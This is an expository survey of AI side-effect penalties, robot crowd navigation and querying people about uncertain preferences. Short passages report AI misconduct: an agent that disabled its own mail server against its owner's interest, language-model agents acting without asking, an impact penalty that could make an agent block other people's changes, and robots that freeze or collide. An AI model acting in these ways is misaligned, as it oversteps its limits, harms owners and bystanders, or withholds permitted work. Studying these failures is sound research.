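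Krakovna, whose relative reachability penalty is also meant to work without a model of human values, largely came to agree with Shah. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that a useful penalty probably can't be neutral, and mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but it may matter a great deal if the water is special, and only someone who knows what people care about can tell the difference. She didn't think neutrality was essential, since a designer can build human preferences into how the penalty describes the world or how it weights different options. She was unsure whether this would be any easier than learning human values in general, though she thought a separate penalty might make the agent's reward function easier to interpret.

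One way to put values in is to list the changes that nobody minds. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post by Turner under the name TurnTrout, proposes a *whitelist* of permitted changes and a penalty for all others. In 100 randomly generated gridworlds with moderate sensor noise, an agent with a whitelist reached every goal without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. If the list is incomplete, the agent misses opportunities but doesn't become dangerous, at least in the simple case. However, the penalty as described also applies to changes that other people make, so an agent might try to prevent those changes.

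For a delivery robot, a whitelist might include driving along a pavement and leaving a parcel on a doorstep. By whitelisting these actions, the designer in effect removes every model in which someone objects to them. This judgement is reasonable but can be wrong, as in the example of the sleeper.

A commenter on the post doubted that any such penalty would matter in the long run. The commenter argued that tasks such as making money or winning a war have many unavoidable side effects, and that an agent needs a detailed model of human values to tell which are acceptable. With such a model, it wouldn't need a separate penalty. TurnTrout answered that the penalty is a safeguard in case the agent's values are wrong. That is a fair defence, but people will be tempted to turn off a safeguard that blocks the task altogether.

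### When doing nothing does harm

Measuring harm against inaction makes sense for a robot carrying parcels, but it is a poor convention when a robot could prevent an accident.

Suppose the robot's set contains a model in which someone lies injured near its route. Stopping to call for help would cost the robot 2 units of task reward and leave the person 30 units better off. With a floor at zero, the robot gets no credit for the 30 units, so calling for help scores −2 under every model and neither rule selects it. If the designer removes the floor and sets λ = 1, the scores become:

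| Plan | Score if nobody is injured | Score if someone is injured | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Call for help | −2 | 28 | −2 | 2 |

The worst-case rule still selects inaction, because the robot would waste 2 units if nobody needed help. Minimax regret selects the call. If the robot can see that the person is injured, it can drop the other model, and then both rules select the call. But removing the floor means counting gains, which earlier led the minimax-regret robot to push v up to 4 at the expense of a person with the goal −v.

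Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that a side-effect penalty must not prevent all high-impact actions, since some may be necessary. In their view, relative reachability, AUP and a later method based on future tasks do not meet this requirement because none distinguishes good high-impact actions from bad ones.

Schimpf and Fluri also describe how a baseline of inaction could disable a penalty. The future-tasks method rewards an agent for staying able to do tasks that it could also have done if it had stayed idle. If someone else's AI system would have destroyed nearly everything while the agent stayed idle, almost no tasks would be possible in the idle world. The agent then gets no reward for staying able to do tasks in the real world, even if it prevented the disaster there, and pursues only its original objective. They call this a hypothesis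 and ran no experiments, but the earlier case of the drone and the refugee camp shows a similar weakness in measuring harm against inaction.

In the comments on their post, one reader suggested that an agent with conflicting objectives should not act, which he called "decision paralysis", and should hand the problem to a human supervisor. Another replied that almost every decision involves a conflict, if only because doing one thing means not doing another. Stopping is workable for a system that makes a few large decisions, but a robot that faces a small conflict at every kerb would hardly move.

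### Robots that freeze in crowds

This kind of paralysis has occurred in practice with robots that move among people. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a person could usually find a way through.

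Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions of where people will walk let a robot cope with a somewhat denser crowd but can't stop it from freezing as the crowd grows. Many researchers had tried to improve the predictions because, when a robot predicts each person's path separately, the area where that person might be grows every second, and soon the areas cover the whole floor. But suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, and scores each path by its length plus penalties for collisions, with lower scores being better. The floor has a fixed area, so as more people cross it, their paths fill more of the space and even the best path's score keeps rising. Uncertainty about the paths can only raise the score further.

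The argument assumes that people walk the same way whatever the robot does, and Trautman identifies this assumption as the real cause of freezing. People in a crowd make room for one another. Two friends walking shoulder to shoulder will usually part to let someone through, but a robot that predicts they will keep their course has to go around them. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. So freezing and the closely related behavior of extreme evasion aren't always safe.

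No model in the robot's set described a person who makes room, so all of them were wrong in the same way. Adding such a model wouldn't have helped a worst-case planner, because the worst case would still be a person who doesn't make room. The designer has to remove or revise the models of uncooperative people.

A robot that assumes everyone will give way to whatever path it chooses becomes dangerously aggressive. Trautman instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together. The method starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor close to 1 when two walkers are far apart and close to 0 when they almost touch. In the most probable combinations, everyone gives way a little. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, new observations outweigh the expectation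 that they will move aside, and the robot goes round them.

Trautman tested this method in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. At nearly one person per square metre, the full version, which also allowed for uncertainty about where people were heading, did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another common method, which reacts to nearby obstacles without predicting cooperation, wasn't good enough above 0.55 people per square metre.

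These results concern collisions and efficiency, and the people involved were visible. Cooperation can't help with the bicycle in the street, because its owner isn't there to make room.

### Limiting what people might do

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a tradeoff in how robots plan around people. Predicting how people will move allows efficient motion, but the safety constraints may fail if someone does something the model doesn't cover. Planning for the worst case, meaning every movement within some physical limit, avoids that problem but is a known cause of freezing in dense crowds.

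A rough calculation shows why. Suppose people can walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction. In two seconds, a person can reach any point within 3 metres, an area of about 28 square metres. With only one person per 10 square metres, an average of 2.8 people could reach any given spot in that time. If people are scattered at random, only about 6% of spots are out of everyone's reach.

Suppose the designer assumes that people won't turn more than 30 degrees from their current direction within those two seconds. Each person can then reach only a sixth of the area, and about 62% of spots are safe. The robot can move again, but those spots may not be safe if someone suddenly turns back for a dropped glove.

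The same kind of assumption matters for people the robot can't see. Suppose the robot passes 1 metre from a parked van, and someone may step out from behind the van. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and must stop before the person reaches its path.

| Fastest speed at which someone might emerge | Time to reach the robot's path | Highest safe speed for the robot |
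|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 1 second | 1.6 metres per second |
| 2 metres per second | 0.5 seconds | 0.6 metres per second |
| 5 metres per second | 0.2 seconds | cannot pass |

If the set includes a sprinting child behind every van, the robot can't use the street unless it keeps further away. If the designer assumes that nobody emerges faster than 2 metres per second, the robot can pass at a slow walking pace, but the guarantee doesn't cover a running child. A city could check this assumption by measuring how fast people step out from behind vans, then decide which speeds the robot should allow for. It has no comparable way to measure how strongly an unknown person would object to a moved bicycle.

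A robot can also start with narrow predictions and widen them only when someone behaves unexpectedly. In the noisy-rationality model from earlier, suppose walking straight on is worth 2 units more to a pedestrian than stepping into the road. The robot considers two values of β equally likely. A careful person (β = 2) steps into the road 2% of the time at each opportunity, and an erratic one (β = 0.1) does so 45% of the time. Before seeing the person do anything, the robot puts the chance of a step into the road at 23%. After the person walks straight on five times, the estimate falls to 4%. If they then step into the road once, it rises to 27%.

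This lets the robot pass ordinary pedestrians without much delay and keep its distance from an erratic one. The method is weakest at a pedestrian's first unexpected step, because the robot's predictions are narrowest just before it. The method also needs a stream of observations, and the person asleep beside the detour does nothing that would show the robot how much they mind the noise.

Recent systems use related ideas. The robot in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) keeps estimating the uncertainty of its predictions as it moves and uses these estimates to guide its behaviour. In tests among dense crowds, each main part of the software took less than 0.1 seconds. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines calibrated regions around people's predicted positions with a limit on conditional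 value at risk.

### What caution costs in a crowd

Several studies from 2026 measure how much performance robots lose as crowds get denser. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), the planner adds a cost for entering areas where it predicts people will be. It had no collisions in 300 trials, but its paths were longer at every level of difficulty than those of the same kind of planner without this cost. The success rate of the planner without the cost fell from 78% in sparse crowds to 18% in dense ones, mostly because of collisions. In dense crowds, the areas to avoid covered much of the floor, and the robot with the added cost tended to wait for people to move. The paper distinguishes this from classical freezing, in which no collision-free path exists, but if the crowd never clears, a delivery robot fails to deliver its parcel in either case.

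The robot in *EvoPlan* (2026) made the opposite trade-off. It worked in a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking around and was supposed to stay 1.2 metres away from each of them. Above roughly one person per 60 square metres, it could no longer find a route that kept this distance, so it came closer to people in order to keep moving. Collisions began at about the same density and averaged about 2.5 per run with 50 people. Even with 50 people, the factory was far less crowded than the university dining hall.

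Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tried to avoid both failures. They trained a simulated robot in a 3-by-3-metre arena with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21. They note that large collision penalties can teach a robot to freeze. Alongside the collision penalty, they therefore used a smaller one for coming too close to people, and reduced it as the number of people nearby increased. A trial counted as a safe success if the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

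| Method | Safe success, 11 pedestrians | Safe success, 17 pedestrians | Safe success, 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness penalty, reduced in crowds | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| Closeness penalty, not reduced | 98% | 92% | 80% |
| No closeness penalty | 96% | 93% | 80% |
| ORCA | 95% | 88% | 75% |

ORCA is an older geometric method that assumes each party will do its share to avoid collisions. It had the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian, which the trained robots did not, but it froze more often as the crowd grew. The robot with the reduced penalty was nearly stationary for less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in more than 98% of trials. But in more than a tenth of trials with 21 pedestrians, it collided with a pedestrian at least once before reaching its goal.

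The advantage of reducing the penalty is also less certain than the averages suggest. With 21 pedestrians, the results for the unreduced penalty had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across random seeds, slightly more than the gap between 80% and 86%. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond.

Reducing the penalty in a crowd resembles lowering λ to get the delivery robot moving, because each person's space then counts for less. That may be acceptable for closeness, since people in a crowded corridor expect less room. It would be harder to defend for the bicycle's owner, who loses just as much in a busy street as in a quiet one.

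## Asking people in order to shrink the set

If the bicycle's owner is within earshot, the robot can ask her before it touches anything. With λ = 1 and only Models 1 and 2 in the set, the best plan that doesn't involve drawing lots has a maximum regret of 4. A truthful answer to "Does anyone need this bicycle here?" would identify the true model and reduce that regret to zero. Asking is worthwhile unless the burden on somebody's time and patience exceeds 4 units.

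A robot on a real street could ask many such questions, though, and people tire of answering them, so much of the research is about which ones it can leave out.

### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that can query its user once before it starts work. The paper describes the world by its features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The user considers each feature either free to change or locked, but the robot knows the status of only some features.

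When the robot acts, it treats every unknown feature as locked and follows the best policy that never enters a state where a locked feature differs from its starting value. This is stricter than a penalty, because no amount of task reward can justify a forbidden change. With ten unknown features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible users, and the robot avoids anything that any of them would forbid. Each answer about one feature halves the number of possible users.

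The robot uses minimax regret only to choose its questions, so a badly chosen question may leave it with a slow route but never with one that the user would forbid.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two other routes avoid the carpet, but the robot has to move a box (box 1 or box 2) and open an inner door. On a fourth route, the robot goes around the boxes and only has to open the door. The user knows whether the boxes hold something fragile, but the robot doesn't. The building also has a third box and another closed door.

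The robot first finds out which features could matter:

1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free and gets the carpet route, so the carpet matters.
2. It locks the carpet and gets the route past box 1, which adds box 1 and the inner door to the list.
3. It locks box 1 as well and gets the route past box 2, which adds box 2.
4. It locks the carpet and both boxes and gets the route round them.
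5. It locks the carpet and the inner door and finds no route at all.

The robot's best policy never touches the third box or the other door, whatever people answer, so the robot doesn't ask about them. The search checks only 5 of the 16 combinations in which the four relevant features can be locked, because a pruning rule shows that the other 11 would produce no new policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that this search finds every policy that could be best under some set of answers. In the worst case, the computation doubles with each additional relevant feature.

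### Which features to ask about

The robot may ask about only k features. The regret of a query is the most that another query of the same size could have improved the result:

regret(q) = largest value, over other queries q′ and over what the user might allow, of [value after asking q′ − value after asking q]

The times in this example are invented. The carpet route takes 8 seconds, the route past box 1 takes 10, the route past box 2 takes 11, and the route that needs only the door takes 14. A long detour that changes nothing takes 20. With k = 2, three of the possible queries compare as follows.

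| Features asked about | What the user allows in the worst case | Time after this query | Time after the best other query | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Box 1 and door only | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Box 1 and door only | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Box 1 and door | Carpet only | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. If the user allows only the door, the robot takes the 14-second route.

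Two theorems let the robot skip many queries. The first rules out queries that can't have lower regret than one it has already checked. For example, asking about box 1 and the door has a regret of 12 because the robot might miss the carpet route. Any other pair that leaves out the carpet has at least as much regret, so the robot can discard it without further calculation.

The second theorem gives the robot a stopping rule. Suppose its working list contains the carpet, box 1 and the door, and for every pair on the list, the missed route that causes the most regret changes only features that are also on the list. Then the best pair on the list is the best pair overall, so the robot never has to consider box 2. How much work this saves depends on the building. On one of the paper's maps, the robot can choose the best two carpets to ask about after looking at only three, while on another it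 has to compare every pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6×6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot moved from one corner to the opposite one and could go only north, east or northeast. It lost no reward for entering a carpeted cell and up to 1 unit for entering any other cell, so it preferred carpets. It didn't know which ones the user wanted kept clean. The left column and top row never had carpets, so there was always a safe route.

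Over 1,500 trials, the method always matched a brute-force search of all queries about relevant features, and it took less computing time than that search as k grew. A greedy method, which builds its query by repeatedly adding the features that seem to reduce regret most, often did as well when k was small but fell behind as k increased. Once k was close to 10, even random questions worked well, because the robot could ask about nearly everything. In tests that varied the number of relevant features, the method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten.

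A variation with doors shows how the greedy method goes wrong. Suppose the user might let the robot open a door only if it closes the door again. With the greedy method, the robot asks whether it may open the door and whether it may leave the door open. With the minimax-regret method, it asks about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step and permission to cross the carpet could save more.

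### Asking until a safe plan turns up

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe route and wants a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy that completes the task or proves that none exists. Staying put doesn't count as success. The robot assigns each feature a probability of being free and uses these probabilities to try to keep the expected number of questions low.

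Suppose there are two routes. Both go through a door, and one also crosses a carpet while the other moves a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box are each free with probability 0.6. It is better to ask about the door first, even though it is less likely to be free, because a no rules out both routes. This takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for picking the most promising route and asking first about the feature most likely to be free.

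Zhang and colleagues find such questions by scoring each feature on how much progress either answer would make. A "no" helps prove that the task is impossible, which requires a locked feature on every route. A "yes" helps prove that a safe route exists, which here requires that the door and either the carpet or the box be free. The door scores 0.75, and the carpet and box each score 0.5.

A slower version of the score also accounts for which proof is more likely to succeed. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the carpet and the box are each free with probability 0.1, the task is probably impossible. The simple score starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average, while the slower one starts with the carpet or the box and needs 2.09. In random grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both came close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal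 question took about 41 seconds each time.

Both papers assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. Both also assume a single user, and the 2020 paper leaves the case of several users for future work.

### Questions about amounts

Yes-or-no permissions don't show how much something matters. Regan and Boutilier instead ask the user whether a given action in a given state is worth at least a number b. They set b halfway between the known bounds, so either answer halves the range. The user doesn't have to think in numbers, because the program can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

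For each action, the program multiplies the width of the reward's range by how often the minimax-regret policy, or the adversary's rival policy, takes that action. It then asks about the reward with the largest result. It doesn't ask about actions that neither policy takes, because learning their rewards can't reduce the regret.

In the random processes with 50 unknown rewards, maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policies were already close to the best after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions proved it. At that point the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. A simpler rule, which always halves the widest range, reduced the total width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly.

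A larger test, with 900 state-action pairs, divided computing resources between two servers. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and on average the program had asked about only 106.5 of the pairs, or 12%. When the program used maximin to choose policies and questions, it asked about 68% of the pairs.

This is encouraging for a robot with a wide set of bystander models, because it suggests that the robot can leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. But every answer in these tests was correct. If a person wrongly says no, the program removes their true reward function from the set, and the guarantee no longer covers them. Regan and Boutilier left the handling of wrong answers to future work.

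### Answers that may be wrong

A robot that plans for the worst case can use an unreliable answer even without probabilities for the bystander's goals. Suppose it has to move a bicycle whose owner wants it either at the railing or in the rack. The right place is worth 5 to the owner and the wrong one 0, while a spot in between is worth 3 either way. Without more information, maximin picks the spot in between.

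Suppose a neighbour offers to say which place the owner prefers, and is right 75% of the time whichever it is. If the robot commits to following the neighbour's advice, the owner can expect 0.75 · 5 = 3.75 under both models. Under maximin, this policy is therefore better than the compromise, which guarantees only 3. The robot needs to know how reliable the neighbour is, and any accuracy above 60% would make following the advice better than the compromise.

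But the robot has to commit before it hears the answer. After the neighbour says "railing", both models are still possible, and the railing is worth 0 if the neighbour is wrong. If the robot applies maximin again at that point, it goes back to the compromise.

Learning from answers also conflicts with the earlier safeguard of giving a maximin agent everything that people already know. The more the agent knows at the start, the more likely it is that this knowledge already determines what it will observe later, whatever the bystander's goal. If so, the agent can't learn anything new about the goal from those observations. There is no obvious way to avoid this conflict without weakening the safeguard.

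### Waiting to be told

An agent might also expect people to tell it what they want later, without being asked. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse an agent that has the same probability p at every step of learning the true reward function in full. Until then, it does best to maximise the average reward over the possible functions, minus a penalty for becoming less able to satisfy them than if it had done nothing. The penalty weight is

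λ = p / (1 − p)

If the agent has an even chance of hearing at each step, λ is 1. If the chance is 1%, λ is about 0.01. (The paper states that λ grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the formula gives the opposite.)

If a person will never tell the agent anything, p is zero and so is λ. The agent then maximises only the average. This argument is a good reason to keep options open for a user who will come back with instructions, but it doesn't protect a cyclist who never finds out which robot moved her bicycle.

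### Users who answer for other people

In the studies so far, the agent asks the person whose wishes it is serving. A user has the right to let a robot dirty the user's own carpet, but not to let it move a stranger's bicycle.

In recent work, language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars, also direct their questions to the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act. Each claim the standard covers must be settled by what the agent has seen, decided by the user, or disclosed to the user while the action can still be undone. An agent could meet this standard without telling anyone else who is affected. The tests in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) check the final state of every simulated business and mailbox, so damage to others can count against the agent, but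 the agent's questions still go to a simulated user.

Agents may also fail to ask when other people are involved. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten language models pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one respect. The share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points when the action was made irreversible, and changed by −17 to +2 points when the result was made visible to other people. This is weak evidence about bystanders, because it comes from only 12 pairs and people who see a result aren't necessarily harmed by it.

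Pochampally also found that all three models tested asked less often when they had to carry out a task than when they judged a proposed action. One model asked in 47.5% of cases when judging but only 4.2% when acting. When the correct decision followed from a written rule, all three were at least 97% accurate. A designer might therefore do better to write rules for when an agent must ask about other people's property than to rely on its judgement.

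Sometimes an agent could ask the other person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that was caught between obeying its owner and keeping a secret for somebody else. It disabled its own mail server, which also stopped its owner from using the server. It could have asked the other person to change their password.

### Bystanders who give no answer

The bystander often isn't part of the conversation. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), most publicly reported incidents harmed people who were not directly or intentionally using the system.

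People who are present may not answer either. In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), a robot in a church spoke to visitors who approached it, and some just looked at it and walked off. Other visitors stood in front of the robot to read a sign about the study, and people who saw them decided not to wait, so asking for consent can also get in people's way.

Passers-by can also misunderstand the question. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) tested a robot that signalled for help in a city by waving a flagpole. Nine passers-by didn't realise it needed help, and two of them thought it was greeting them.

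A robot that asks for permission has to decide how to interpret silence. If it treats silence as a refusal, as Zhang and colleagues' robot would, it can do no more than it could before asking. If it treats silence as permission, it may harm someone who didn't understand the question or wasn't there to hear it.

The robot could also act first and then tell the person how to object, for example by leaving a note on the railing. This suits changes that are easy to reverse, and the robot could learn from a complaint. Few published designs seem to give people a way to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of them, but only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action, and it concerned AI design in general, not a working agent. One person did most of the coding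 of the documents, and the systems may have had procedures that the documents left out.

### Disagreement and exaggeration

Asking everybody can stop a robot from acting, just as a large model set can. If ten people would each independently agree to a plan with probability 90%, all ten agree only about 35% of the time. Questions about permission also favour leaving things as they are, because they let a cyclist object to the robot moving her bicycle but give a wheelchair user who needs it moved no way to say so.

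People's answers may not reflect settled preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold or made them up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from data used to train language models, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

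People may also exaggerate, and a worst-case rule rewards them for it. At λ = 0.5, the worst-case robot takes the detour, and the bicycle's owner loses 7 units. If she claims a loss of more than 12, the robot does nothing and she loses nothing. Minimax regret has the same weakness. At λ = 1, it selects the detour but switches to doing nothing if she claims a loss of more than 16. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, she only has to say that a feature is locked, and she loses nothing by saying so even if the change would barely affect her.

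*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a similar problem affects a language-model training method that maximises the value to the worst-off rater. In its example, option *a* is worth 1/2 to each of two raters, while option *b* is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. If both are honest, the method picks *a*. If the first rater claims *a* is worth nothing, the method picks *b*, so the first rater gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/8.

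Designers can try to reward honest answers, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between removing the incentive to lie and getting a good final policy. It also describes payment schemes that can draw out truthful answers when nobody can check them. Some of these schemes compare one person's answer with other people's, which wouldn't help when a bicycle owner is the only one who knows her loss.

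Behaviour is harder to fake when faking it leaves people worse off. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that first watches several people make choices and then acts to maximise their total payoff. People may choose misleadingly to influence the robot, but they bear the consequences of any bad choice they make. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions, their work reveals their preferences.

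A cyclist who walks past a nearer rack to use the railing also accepts a longer walk, and she probably isn't doing it to influence a robot. But the robot can use this evidence only if it has watched her before.
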